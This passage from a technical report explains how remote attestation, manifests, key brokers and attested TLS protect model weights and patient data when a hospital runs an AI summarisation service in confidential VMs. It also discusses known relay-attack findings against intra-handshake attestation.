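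The same caution applies to TDX. *Intel TDX Module ABI*, from ksayid's notes on the technology, describes the three host-supplied hashes as a way for a remote verifier to distinguish who built a VM, who owns it and how it is configured. That works if the verifier trusts the host that supplied them, or if measured code in the VM checks them. Otherwise, MROWNER contains only the host's claim about the owner.

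Labels have the same weakness. Secret Network, which offers confidential VMs on SEV-SNP, uses FAMILY_ID for a VM's type and size, such as "prod-small-sev", and IMAGE_ID for a version number. These strings are chosen by a person, and AMD's firmware does not check whether they are true. Secret Network is stricter with the file that lists the VM's containers, which it includes in the launch measurement with the firmware, kernel and file systems.

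AMD gives the VM's owner a better way to identify itself in the report. The owner can sign an identity block that contains the expected launch digest, the VM's policy, the two labels and a security version number. The host supplies this block at launch, and the firmware won't complete the launch if the digest or policy differs or the signature fails. Every later report includes the hash of the owner's public key. If the hospital finds the hash of its own key there, it knows that the firmware checked the VM against a block the hospital had signed. But the block isn't tied to one VM, so the host can reuse it to start another copy. The hospital can therefore tell from the key hash who approved the image, but not who started this VM or why.

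Including a tenant's public key in the measured configuration is more useful than including the tenant's name if the workload accepts only requests signed with the matching private key. The workload can then verify the tenant's identity on each request. The operator can still start a second copy of the hospital's VM, but only the hospital can use it.

### Containers, weights and policies

A registry identifies a container image by its digest, the hash of a short document that lists the hashes of the image's layers. Unlike a name such as "summariser:latest", which can later point to different software, a digest always refers to the same image. But the VM usually downloads the container after launch, so software in the boot image has to check which containers to accept.

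Model weights also arrive late, and they are large. Tsyrulnikov defines three ways to reduce a model to one SHA-256 value: hash a single weights file, hash several files joined in alphabetical order, or hash a manifest that lists each file's hash. The manifest can also cover the tokenizer and configuration files. They belong in it because a changed tokenizer can alter the model's answers even if every weight is the same. The provider can sign the manifest, so that the VM checks one signature and then checks each file against its listed hash.

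With a plain hash, the VM must read a whole file before it can verify any part of it, and must then keep that copy in protected memory because the host could change the file on disk before the VM reads it again. A hash tree lets the VM verify each block of the file as it reads it and use it immediately. The provider splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single root remains. With 4 MB blocks, a 100 GB model has 25,000 blocks, and checking one against the root takes about 15 hashes beyond the block's own.

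A run-time policy is a text file, so an ordinary hash is enough. In all these cases, the hash only identifies the file. The hospital can use it to confirm that it got the weights the provider named, but not to find out how well the model summarises.

### The hospital's manifest

Suppose the hospital and the model provider agree on a manifest with four entries: the container image's digest, the model's root hash, the hospital's public key and the hash of a policy file. The policy file lists the destinations the workload may connect to.

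On SEV-SNP, the host passes the manifest's SHA-256 hash as HOST_DATA, a field of exactly 32 bytes. On TDX, a SHA-384 hash fits MRCONFIGID in the same way. The host also gives the manifest to an agent, a small program in the measured boot image. The agent hashes the manifest it receives, requests a report from the hardware and compares its hash with HOST_DATA in the report. If they match, the agent loads only the container, model and policy that the manifest names.

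Now somebody adds one allowed destination to the policy file, the address of a new logging service.

| Value | After the change |
|---|---|
| Container digest, model hash, hospital's key | Same |
| Hash of the policy file | Different |
| Hash of the manifest, and so HOST_DATA | Different |
| MEASUREMENT | Same |
| REPORT_DATA | Different, as in every report, because the nonce is new |

A verifier whose reference value is the old manifest hash rejects the VM. This is correct even if the logging service is legitimate, because the hospital has not yet approved it. Once the hospital checks the address and registers the new hash, the same VM passes. A verifier that compares only MEASUREMENT accepts the VM both before and after the approval, because the firmware, kernel and agent have not changed.

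A dishonest host can also pass the old hash as HOST_DATA and give the agent the new manifest. The evidence then matches every reference value, and only the agent's own check of the manifest against HOST_DATA prevents the VM from starting with the extra destination. The verifier can rely on that check because MEASUREMENT covers the agent's code, so checking HOST_DATA is useful only if the verifier also checks MEASUREMENT.

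TDX allows a simpler method. The agent extends RTMR3 with the hash of whatever manifest it received, so the host does not supply the value, and the verifier rejects the register value that a substituted manifest produces. On either platform, the hospital could also build the policy into the boot image. A change to the policy would then change the launch measurement, but every new address would require a new image.

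The manifest also needs a fixed encoding. Without one, an extra space or a change in the order of entries would produce a new hash and a rejection, even though the meaning was the same. The hash shows only that something changed, so the hospital needs both versions of the manifest to see that one address differs.

### C8s

Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, software that distributes them over a group of machines. Its control plane decides what runs where, and in managed services the cloud provider operates it. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design from the company Confidential.ai that treats the control plane as hostile. The control plane can request any container, but software inside the protected environment refuses to run unapproved ones.

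By default, each pod boots in its own confidential VM. The launch digest covers the boot software and the initial state of the virtual processors, and anyone with the same inputs can calculate it beforehand. Asad and colleagues offer three ways to handle the container image, which arrives later.

- The measured configuration can list the permitted image digests. This gives the strongest guarantee, but every change to the list requires a new configuration and a new launch digest.
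- The configuration can contain the customer's public key, and an agent in the VM accepts only images that the customer has signed. This is the default for platforms with many tenants, because a customer can release new software without changing the launch digest.
- The customer can encrypt the image and release the key only to approved VMs. Encryption keeps the image's contents secret but does not prove to a verifier which image is running.

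A signing key that only the hospital can use identifies the hospital in the launch measurement. The verifier can confirm that the VM runs something the hospital signed, but not which version.

C8s's verifier is the Certificate Distribution Service, which also runs in confidential VMs. It checks each new pod's evidence and issues a certificate for a key generated inside the pod if the attestation report contains the key's hash. Other pods accept connections only from holders of these certificates. The certificates last hours, and a pod has to attest again to renew one. If the operator removes an image from the list of allowed images, its pods lose access when their certificates expire.

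C8s can instead put a whole machine, with many pods, inside one confidential VM. The hardware then measures only the machine's boot software. A plug-in checks each container against a signed list before starting it. An attestation service in the VM then combines the machine's report with the container's digest, the pod's identity and the pod's key, and signs the result. The container's digest therefore comes from measured software, since the hardware does not measure the container itself. The pods can share a GPU, which they cannot do in separate VMs, but a flaw in the shared kernel could let one pod read another's memory. The default suits the hospital better because the hospital has a GPU to itself.

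Asad and colleagues treat the workload provider's operators as untrusted, but their design still relies on the operator to sign the list of allowed images and to check the certificate service by hand when installing it. An operator who lists a malicious image can obtain valid certificates for it. The service publishes its current and previous lists, so an attentive customer could notice the image, but two further updates would remove the bad list from view. A complete public history remains future work.

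C8s also conflicts with AMD's report format in one detail. To show that evidence is recent, it puts a signed timestamp in REPORT_DATA and a public key in a separate field for keys, but AMD's format has no second field for the VM's own data. An implementation could put a hash of both values in REPORT_DATA, but the client could then no longer perform the check that Asad and colleagues specify, which requires the field to equal the signature exactly.

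### The Confidential Containers path

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, also gives each pod its own confidential VM, which the Kata Containers software starts. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* sets out a full configuration for it, from the server's firmware to the network, and names who is responsible for each layer.

The boot image contains a minimal operating system and its kernel. The customer must register the boot image's SHA-256 digest with the reference value service before the key broker releases production keys. After booting, the VM downloads the workload's container image itself, so the host does not unpack it. The model provider and application owner sign the container image with the cosign tool and deliver the model as encrypted layers. If those layers belong to the same image, the container image's digest also covers the encrypted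 model.

The run-time policy is a set of rules, written in the Rego language, that govern what the host may ask the VM to do. NVIDIA excludes remote log-ins and commands started from outside. The rules are passed in an annotation, which is text attached to the pod's description, and go through the control plane. A hostile control plane could replace them, so the evidence has to include their hash. The template does not specify a field for the hash, but HOST_DATA and MRCONFIGID would be suitable.

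There is no entry for the tenant either. The hospital would have to put its key into the policy or the container, or rely on a release rule at the key broker. The platform operator and security team are responsible for the list of permitted outbound connections, which comes under networking. Because the list is kept there, somebody could add the logging service from the hospital's example to it without changing any value in the evidence.

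The template's tests are useful but could go further. NVIDIA requires five deliberate faults to end in refusal: a modified boot image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired certificates or similar supporting data, the wrong type of runtime and an attempt to run a command inside the pod. The hospital should add tests for three faults missing from this list, an altered Rego policy, a substituted model and an unsigned container, because they test the bindings it cares about most.

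### Receipts for single answers

The hospital can use attestation to check a VM, but an auditor may later ask which model wrote a particular summary and from which record. Tsyrulnikov, of the company Cyntrisec, proposes a signed receipt for each completed inference. It contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation document, along with the measurement registers, the time and several descriptive labels. A typical receipt is smaller than 1 KB.

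To use a receipt as proof that a TEE was involved, the auditor must verify both its signature and the attestation document behind it. The auditor obtains the document, checks that its hash matches the receipt, and verifies it through the hardware vendor's certificates. The document must contain the key that signed the receipt or, on TDX, a hash that covers the key. Every register in the receipt must equal the one in the document, the values must be acceptable, and debugging must be off. The auditor also needs protection against replay, either a nonce of their own or a record of the receipt numbers already seen. Tsyrulnikov allows people to skip these steps and keep receipts as an ordinary signed log, but they must not then present the log as evidence of a TEE.

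The workload selects which optional registers to include in the receipt. On TDX, these are RTMR2 and RTMR3, which identify the container platform and the workload. An auditor who accepts a receipt without them has verified only the layers below the container platform.

Even when a receipt passes every check, its request and response hashes only commit the workload to two pieces of text. They do not prove that the model produced the response from the request, and the model hash does not prove that the workload loaded those weights. Both conclusions depend on the measured code working as intended, so someone must have reviewed that code. The attestation document usually dates from the workload's start, which may have been days before the inference.

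One field uses self-description well because it can only count against the workload. The workload labels itself "production" or "evaluation". An auditor checking production use must reject "evaluation" but must not count "production" as evidence, so a test system gains nothing by lying. Tsyrulnikov notes that the IETF's remote attestation group removed an earlier field in which devices stated their own security level, because such a statement proves nothing.

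The hospital could use these receipts only in part. Version 1 of the format covers TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves but not SEV-SNP. It also covers only the CPU's side, and nobody may present a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. The hospital should treat the hashes with some care, because anyone who can guess a short request can check the guess by hashing it. The format is an individual draft, and version 02 of that draft expires on 6 January 2027.

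### What stays outside the evidence

Anything the workload reads after the last measurement can change without affecting the evidence. In the hospital's case, this could include the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each request), the list of tools the model may call, and settings downloaded from a configuration server. Somebody could add an instruction to put the patient's home address in every summary, or give the model a tool that sends e-mail, and the boot image, container and weights would still have the approved hashes.

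A receipt might not reveal the change. Tsyrulnikov lets the workload define which bytes count as the request, and these may differ from what the model receives. If the hospital's software sends a patient record and the workload then adds the system prompt, the request hash may cover only the record. The receipt includes a policy version, but only as an informational text label with no corresponding hash.

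The hospital can add the hashes of the system prompt and tool list to its manifest and have the agent refuse anything else. The hospital then has to approve every edit to the prompt, which is reasonable for a summarisation service but tiresome for a team that adjusts its prompts daily. Patients' records and users' questions cannot go into a manifest because nobody knows them in advance, but receipts can record their hashes afterwards. Asad and colleagues state that their plug-in checks image digests, not what approved software does with its input.

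### New reference values after every update

Even a one-line security fix to the kernel changes the launch measurement, so the verifier will reject the patched VM until someone registers the new value.

On SEV-SNP, the measurement also varies with the VM's size, because the firmware measures a page of initial register values for each virtual processor. A hospital with three VM sizes needs three launch values for each release, and six while the old and new releases run side by side. New VMs get no keys if the hospital registers their values too late, and a vulnerable version remains acceptable if the hospital leaves its old value on the list.

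Signatures and version numbers reduce the need for new launch values. In C8s, a new container needs a signature from the customer's key but no new launch value. AMD's identity block includes a security version number, so a verifier can accept every image that the hospital has signed from a certain version upwards. However, the verifier then depends on whoever holds the signing key. Unless it also requires a minimum version, it will still accept old signed images, including those with known flaws.

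The operator updates the platform's firmware on a different schedule. AMD lets the host replace the SEV-SNP firmware while VMs are running and roll back to the previous version until it commits the new one. The attestation report therefore lists the launch, current and committed versions. A hospital that wants to exclude a firmware flaw should set a minimum for the committed version as well as the current one, because the host can still roll back to the committed version.

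These values have to be published in a form that verifiers can read. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), a draft with an expiry date of 17 January 2026, proposes a standard format for SEV-SNP reference values and the accompanying keys. A common format would spare the hospital from copying hashes by hand, but the hospital would still have to decide, for each release, whether to trust the software behind the new hash with its patients' records.

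## How does attestation lead to the release of keys?

The provider ships the model weights encrypted and leaves the key with the key broker, so booting the approved image on approved hardware is not enough to give the hospital's VM a usable model.

### One key release, message by message

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, six of the twelve steps happen before the VM makes any request. The model provider signs the workload image, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. Other parties register the reference values and prepare the machines, and the VM starts. The weights may take up 100 GB, but only the key that decrypts them, typically 32 bytes long, has to go through the protocol.

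NVIDIA has the broker send the key over a secure channel, without specifying how to build one. A common method uses a public key that the VM includes in its evidence:

1. Software in the VM generates a key pair in protected memory and asks the broker for the model key.
2. The broker replies with a fresh nonce.
3. The VM hashes the nonce, its public key and the GPU's evidence together and passes the result to the trusted hardware as report data. The hardware signs it along with the launch measurement.
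4. The VM sends the signed report, the GPU's evidence and the public key to the broker.
5. A verifier checks the signatures, recomputes the hash and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The broker applies the provider's release policy, which determines whether this workload may have this key for this tenant.
7. The broker encrypts the model key with the VM's public key and sends it. The VM decrypts it with the private key and starts loading the weights.
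8. The broker records the request, the policy version and the decision.

Each element stops a different attack or mistake.

| Missing element | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fresh nonce | An attacker replays a report from a VM that was sound at the time. If that VM's private key has since leaked, the attacker can decrypt the reply |
| Key pair made inside the TEE | The host supplies the key pair, keeps a copy and decrypts the model key |
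| Public key hashed into the evidence | The host replaces the VM's public key with its own, and the broker encrypts the model key for the host |
| Appraisal | A VM in debug mode or an ordinary server gets the key |
| Release policy | Any customer who starts the same approved image gets the key |
| Encryption to the VM's public key | Whoever controls a point where the network encryption ends can read the model key |
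| Audit record | After somebody finds a flaw, the provider can't tell which VMs received the key |

The evidence does not directly prove that the VM made its own key pair. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting it, so a valid report authenticates the public key's hash but not how the VM generated the key or who else has the private half. The verifier has to infer that from the measured code, which needs good random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They also warn that two VMs restored from the same saved state may generate the same key.

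The release policy must also identify the right workload. When C8s pods share one confidential VM, a broker that checked only the launch measurement would give any pod another pod's secrets. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* addresses this with a workload identity that covers the container image and its start-up arguments. A pod that runs the right image with different arguments can fetch the encrypted weights but gets no key. The arguments matter because one option may turn on detailed logging of patient records.

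### Decrypting, signing, identifying and logging in

The hospital's VM may need keys and credentials for several purposes, and the damage from a leak depends on the purpose.

| Authority | Use in the hospital's VM | What someone with a copy can do | Effect of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the model | Load the weights | Decrypt any copy of those weights, offline and indefinitely | Prevents future releases only |
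| Sign outputs | Mark a summary as coming from this service | Forge summaries | Recipients who check for revoked keys reject new forgeries |
| Hold a TLS identity | Prove the service's name to the hospital's software | Impersonate the service | Clients reject the certificate once they learn of the revocation or it expires |
| Use a short-lived credential | Read from the patient-record database | Read the same records | Access ends at expiry, or earlier if the database checks for revocation |

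The record database probably can't interpret attestation evidence. *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, 2026) proposes a credential broker for such services. The broker checks the workload's attestation and then gives it an ordinary certificate or token, which the database accepts as before. The hospital doesn't have to rewrite its database, but the database cannot verify that the broker checked the evidence.

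Novak describes three ways to supply credentials. The broker can issue a new certificate to each workload, hand out a stored certificate with its private key, or hand out a bearer token, a string that works for whoever presents it. Novak calls sharing a private key unorthodox, but defends it because an outside certificate authority might mistake hundreds of simultaneous requests for an attack. However, when workloads share a key, one compromised workload exposes the identity of all the others. The July 2026 draft is unfinished and does not yet specify how to issue short-term bearer tokens.

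A certificate also doesn't show where its private key is stored. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, notes that a TLS connection proves that the other party has the private key, but not that protected hardware holds it. Evidence from when the certificate was issued isn't enough, because the workload or its hardware may have changed since. Mihalcea therefore wants fresh evidence about the key, tied to the current connection.

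### Why the broker cannot take a key back

Once the VM has decrypted the model key, the broker has no control over the VM's copy. The broker can request that the VM erase it, and measured code may do so reliably, but this does not erase any copy an attacker has already taken. Fresh evidence that the VM runs the approved code would not reveal an earlier theft.

The hospital's VM does not need the key after start-up, because the decrypted weights are already on the GPU. NVIDIA requires a test in which the provider disables a key and decryption then fails during boot or start-up. Passing this test shows that the VM cannot start again once the key is disabled, but a VM that is already serving could continue until somebody stops it or its own software shuts it down.

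A lease makes that shutdown automatic. The broker grants the key for a fixed period, such as an hour, and the VM must attest again to renew it. If the renewal fails, measured code erases the key and unloads the model. This works well for retiring an old version that still behaves as designed, but does little against a compromised VM, which can ignore the expiry time. The VM also needs a trustworthy clock, because the host could delay the expiry by supplying a false time.

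Rotation replaces the old key with a new one, which can protect all patient records written from then on. A model provider has to encrypt the weights again, and anyone with the old key and the old encrypted file can still read them, so rotation protects the next version of the model better than the current one.

Keeping a signing key in a separate service gives the provider more control. The VM sends the service a hash of each summary and receives a signature, but never the key. The service can limit the number of requests, log them, or stop signing immediately if the VM fails attestation. A compromised VM can still get false summaries signed while it has access to the service, but not after it loses access.

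Novak suggests a similar arrangement for TLS identities. The broker encrypts the credential to a key available only to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that performs cryptographic operations without revealing its keys. The workload then uses the TPM to authenticate without having access to the private key. If the TPM is virtual, it too has to run where the host can't read its memory. This approach can't keep the weights out of the VM, because even a separate decryption service would have to return the decrypted weights for the model to run.

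### Relaying evidence over TLS

Like the model provider, the hospital has something to release. Before it sends a patient record, it needs to know that its encrypted connection ends inside the attested VM. In ordinary TLS, the two sides agree on temporary keys during an opening exchange called the handshake, and the server proves its name with a certificate. The certificate doesn't describe the software on the server, so attested TLS adds evidence about that software.

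Evidence alone does not make the connection safe. Suppose the hospital's software reaches an attacker's server and sends it a nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine VM and returns the VM's valid report to the hospital. If the report contains only the nonce and the measurements, it passes every check, and the hospital sends its records to the attacker. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attacker can also pass each request on to the real service, so that the answers look normal.

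Channel binding is meant to prevent this by including in the evidence a value specific to one connection. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions. Both ends must derive a value specific to the session. They must use it to derive separate values for the client and server, so that one side's evidence cannot stand in for the other's. The attesting environment must then include the appropriate value in the evidence it signs. A verifier that turns the evidence into an attestation result must carry the binding over into that result.

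Ritz and colleagues treat key substitution as a separate problem. A genuine TEE could produce evidence correctly bound to a session while the private key that authenticates the connection is outside the TEE. Channel binding does not rule this out, so the evidence must also show that the TEE created and protects the key.

### The flaw in intra-handshake attestation

Protocols differ in when they send the evidence. In intra-handshake attestation, the server sends it during the handshake, before the connection has the keys that will encrypt application data. In post-handshake attestation, the server sends it after those keys exist.

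Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet reported the flaw that vendors were discussing in August 2026, in research that the security conference ESORICS has accepted for publication. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to examine seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake, and found that all seven allowed relay attacks. In the August version of their draft, Sardar and colleagues break the result down by the secret to which each method ties the evidence.

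| Value in the evidence | Secret from the key exchange | Client's handshake key | Client's application-data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client nonce, the server's public key, or an attestation nonce with that key | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| An early exporter (a value derived from the connection's secrets), alone or in combination | Bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| The researchers' proposed method | Bound | Bound | Not bound |

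The last column matters most to the hospital because the application-data key encrypts the patient records. Sardar and colleagues conclude that intra-handshake attestation alone may not be able to bind evidence to that key without extra assumptions. They believe post-handshake attestation can do this, and they urge developers to switch to it.

The relay attack is more serious when the evidence includes only a nonce, because the attacker then needs no stolen key. If the evidence also includes the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) describes such a case in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of the confidential AI system Cocos AI, where an attacker who extracts the temporary TLS key can relay the session. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* adds that extracting the key takes physical access or an advanced attack on the processor, such as a side-channel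 attack.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity, but classifies the attack as local and highly complex. Sardar and colleagues compare this score with those of other published flaws, which range from 2.5 to 5.9, to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. That comparison is shaky because two physical attacks in their list have no score, and because a severity score measures one flaw in one product rather than the maturity of a technology.

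*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, an earlier analysis by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, found diversion attacks, in which a client trying to reach one server is connected to another. The attacks affected Intel's RA-TLS, which produces evidence before the handshake, and an IETF draft for attestation during the handshake. Mihalcea recommends binding the evidence to the machine identifier that the infrastructure provider assigns, because two machines running the same approved software otherwise look alike.

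### How the vendors replied

The vendors have largely accepted the finding. *Cocos AI Attested TLS* acknowledges that the relay attacks affect Cocos AI and lists three other systems: Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. According to Sardar and colleagues, the Consortium's project was archived on 22 July 2026, and the company Privasys moved two of its products to post-handshake attestation on 4 September.

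In September, Sardar and colleagues still counted Contrast and Meta's system, including a revised specification from Meta, as vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), published on 27 September, suggests that Edgeless Systems has since addressed at least one such flaw in Contrast.

The vendor Anjuna replied that the flaw is in one kind of protocol, not in the hardware or in attestation. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends attesting each TEE first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and then using that secret to set up the connection. An attacker without the secret could not take the VM's place. This design is reasonable and close to the key release described above.

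But Van Lare, whose company sells a product built this way, claims too much for it by assuming that an impostor cannot pass attestation. An attacker who rents genuine hardware and starts the same image can pass unless the release policy also checks whose VM it is. The secret also has to reach the VM safely. An attacker who can extract a temporary TLS key from a VM might also extract the key that decrypts the secret, or the secret itself.

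TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, attests that the server's temporary contribution to the key exchange came from inside the protected VM, and holds back outbound traffic until that check succeeds. It requires no changes to applications or certificates. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proposes proof that a machine belongs to a trusted organisation whose premises rule out physical attacks. Under its assumptions, this also stops relay attacks on protocols that bind a server key, because stealing the key would require physical access. However, the hospital would again rely on the operator's physical security.

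### The SEAT working group

The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group is meant to standardise how attestation works with TLS, but it has not produced a standard. Mihalcea's goals and Ritz and colleagues' architecture are still individual drafts, from June and July 2026. An earlier draft described a protocol that sent evidence during the handshake. Its authors withdrew the draft on 23 July, after the relay finding.

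The main remaining dispute is whether to keep intra-handshake attestation. Ritz and colleagues allow intra-handshake attestation, post-handshake attestation, or both. They say using both suits small devices and long connections, because the client can refuse an unsound server before exchanging any data and check it again later. Sardar and colleagues see no security benefit in using both over post-handshake attestation alone.

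They also disagree about which value should go into the evidence. Ritz and colleagues accept a public value, such as a hash of the handshake messages, because fresh temporary keys make it unique to each session. Sardar and colleagues hold that only a value derived from a secret shared by the two ends stops a relay. They have published their models and report that other participants in the group have reproduced the results. Sardar is also an author of the main post-handshake proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome.

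Post-handshake attestation also has a practical weakness, because the connection opens before the check has finished. Ritz and colleagues warn that a failed check cannot protect data already sent. The hospital's software would have to hold back patient records until attestation succeeds, for instance with a small helper program that blocks application data. Repeating the check during a long connection likewise protects only data sent afterwards.

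### EnclaveX admits one copy of a VM

An operator can start a second copy of the hospital's approved VM and use it to request the same keys. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. The system's central component, the Configuration and Attestation Service (CAS), acts as both verifier and key broker and runs in its own TEE.

The user first attests CAS and gives it a policy. For each new VM, CAS also receives a policy extension containing that VM's identifier. After the VM boots, a module in its measured kernel has the GPUs attested and sends CAS the reports for the VM and GPUs. If the reports satisfy the policy, CAS gives the module a signing key and marks the VM and GPUs as attested. According to Schambach and colleagues, this guarantees that only one instance of the VM is admitted. If the operator started its own copy first, CAS would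 refuse the user's VM, and the user would at least notice.

The VM still does not have the model key. The kernel module hashes the AI application and signs the hash, and CAS releases the secrets only if the hash matches the policy. Schambach and colleagues added this step because a Kubernetes administrator may be able to open a command line inside a confidential VM. They want the keys to go to the application rather than to everything in the VM. They also disable memory dumps so that the administrator cannot copy the application's memory that way.

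Schambach and colleagues tested EnclaveX on one H200 GPU with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. EnclaveX added no measurable slowdown to an ordinary confidential VM because the application ran in a simulation mode that relies on the VM's memory encryption and adds none of its own. As a result, only software separates the application from an administrator inside the VM. They report no attempts to break that separation or to start a second copy of a VM.

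The confidential VM itself was much slower than an unprotected one. Its throughput was 35.0% to 62.8% lower, with the smallest losses at the largest batches, and it took 11.2% to 38.3% longer to produce the first token. These losses are much larger than those on tuned Blackwell systems and closer to what Asad and Grunseid found with untuned software, but the studies used different GPUs and models.

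Attestation of the VM and GPU took an average of 1.16 seconds, and checking the application added about 0.015 seconds. These figures leave out some of the work in a real key release:

- The verifier ran on the same machine as the VM and used cached Intel certificates, so there was almost no network delay.
- The processor was a pre-production model, and the team skipped Intel's explicit check of its signed evidence.
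- The verifier software did not recognise all of the H200's measurements, so the team ignored the unknown ones.
- The team installed the module's signing key by hand instead of having the key service release it after attestation.

The results show that the extra application check adds little overhead. Schambach and colleagues also list full verification of the attestation chain among their security tests, but the results do not establish that the complete chain works.

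### Requests that must end in refusal

A key-release system should fail closed, meaning it releases no keys when a check fails or cannot be completed. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* gives tests for this that an operator can run before deploying a system to production.

| Condition | Required result |
|---|---|
| Unapproved guest image or launch measurement | The VM gets no key |
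| Changed firmware, processor count or type, disk image or launch policy | The VM gets no key |
| GPU outside the required confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails |
| Expired or missing certificates or similar supporting data | Attestation fails before any key release |
| Key-management service or its hardware unavailable, or policy refuses the request | The workload stops with an error that staff can act on |
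| Model provider has disabled the key | Decryption fails at boot or start-up |
| Attempt to use SSH, a debugger, the console or a memory dump | The attempt fails, or follows an emergency procedure that does not expose the model or key |

NVIDIA also includes a test that must succeed, in which an approved VM attests and receives a harmless sample key. Without it, a broken system that refused every request would pass all the tests in the table. The operator records the reason for each refusal, such as the measurement that differed or the policy version that applied, so that staff can tell an attack from an expired certificate.

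NVIDIA's nine listed tests do not cover the whole key-release protocol. None replays old evidence, replaces the VM's public key or starts a second copy of an approved VM. NVIDIA states elsewhere that its verifier rejects stale evidence, but a hospital would want to confirm this on its own system.

Staff may be most tempted to work around the outage test. If the key service fails while the hospital's VM is serving, the VM can continue with the model it has already loaded. But if the VM restarts during the outage, it gets no key, and doctors get no summaries until the service returns. Keeping a spare copy of the key on the operator's disk would solve that, but it would also let the operator decrypt the model without attestation. A second key broker that applies the same policy would shorten the outage without creating that bypass.

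## Where is the current phase kept, and can it be rolled back?

Fresh evidence shows the key broker what a VM is running now, but not whether the same VM received the model key yesterday or whether the provider has since retired it. Somebody has to store those facts, and the hospital's VM can't do it alone, because the operator controls its disk and can restart it at any time.

### The four phases as a state machine

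A state machine is a set of states with a list of the permitted transitions between them. For the hospital's VM, the list could look like this:

| Transition | Condition | What the VM may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Boot to provisioning | The broker accepts the evidence for the VM and GPU | Receive the model key once |
| Provisioning to serving | The weights match the manifest, and the VM has erased the model key | Read patient records and return summaries |
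| Serving to boot | The VM restarts, which clears its memory | Attest again, with its past use still on record |
| Any phase to retired | The hospital or the provider withdraws this VM | Nothing that needs a key |

The rules forbid every other transition. An attacker who takes control during serving through a crafted document can't go straight back to provisioning and request the model key again. They would first have to restart the VM, which would load the approved image and remove their code from memory. No transition leads out of the retired phase. Each phase can also have its own list of permitted destinations for outbound traffic.

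The phase state has two parts, the current phase and the permissions the VM has used up. A restart can safely return a VM to the boot phase unless somebody has retired that VM, but a restart must never restore used permissions. This difference largely decides where each part can be stored.

### Phases in the device

Some devices keep their own phase. TDISP, the PCIe standard for assigning a device to a confidential VM, gives each assigned interface a small state machine. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes the standard as an optional extension of PCIe. According to the chip-design company Cadence, the interface starts in CONFIG_UNLOCKED, a state in which data are not secure. A lock request moves it to CONFIG_LOCKED, a start request moves it to RUN, and a stop request returns it to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. The device returns an error if, for example,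 the encryption on the link is not in a secure state. The VM can inspect the device in the locked state, before any patient data reach it.

NVIDIA's GPUs have a simpler switch, the "ready state". In confidential mode, a GPU accepts no workloads until somebody sets it to ready. NVIDIA warns that successful attestation does not set the state automatically, so the user or the control software has to run a separate command. Google Cloud tells its customers to repeat the command after every reboot.

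The documented command only sets the GPU's ready state and includes no attestation result. A ready GPU therefore shows only that privileged software ran the command, not that the GPU passed attestation. The hospital needs measured start-up code that attests the GPU first and sets the ready state only if it passes.

According to an article in ACM Queue, the H100 stores the control bit for its confidential mode more durably, in non-volatile memory, and a change takes effect only after a reset. The reset scrubs the GPU's memory and clears its registers before the next tenant gets the card, so an operator can't expose the hospital's records by switching the mode off.

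These device states can keep the GPU out of use until the VM has checked it, but they don't record whether the provider has retired the model or how many outputs the VM has released.

### Phases in a measurement register

A measurement register can record every phase that a VM has entered since it started, because software can only extend it:

r′ = H(r || event)

Here r is the old value, H is a hash function, and || joins two inputs end to end. Going back to an earlier value would require an event that hashes to it, and finding one is not feasible.

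systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems, uses this for what it calls boot phases. It extends register 11 of the TPM with a short string at each stage. In a normal run these are "enter-initrd", "leave-initrd", "sysinit", "ready", "shutdown" and "final". The initrd is a small temporary file system that Linux uses before it opens the main disk. According to systemd's *TPM2 PCR MEASUREMENTS*, administrators can define further phases.

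Suppose the register holds r₀ before the first phase:

- r₁ = H(r₀ || "enter-initrd")
- r₂ = H(r₁ || "leave-initrd")
- r₃ = H(r₂ || "sysinit")
- r₄ = H(r₃ || "ready")

The administrator can seal the disk's encryption key to r₁, so that the TPM decrypts the key only while the register holds r₁. Start-up code in the initrd gets the key and opens the disk. Once systemd has added "leave-initrd", the register holds r₂ and the TPM no longer decrypts the key. An attacker who breaks into a network service later, when the register holds r₄, can't get the key from the TPM. systemd's term for the sequence of strings that identifies a stage is "phase path".

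The hospital could use the same method to separate provisioning from serving. On TDX, the agent would extend RTMR3 with "serving" before it accepted the first patient record. The key broker would release the model key only to a VM whose register did not yet contain that entry. SEV-SNP reports have no such registers, so a VM on AMD hardware would need a TPM or an outside record to track the phase.

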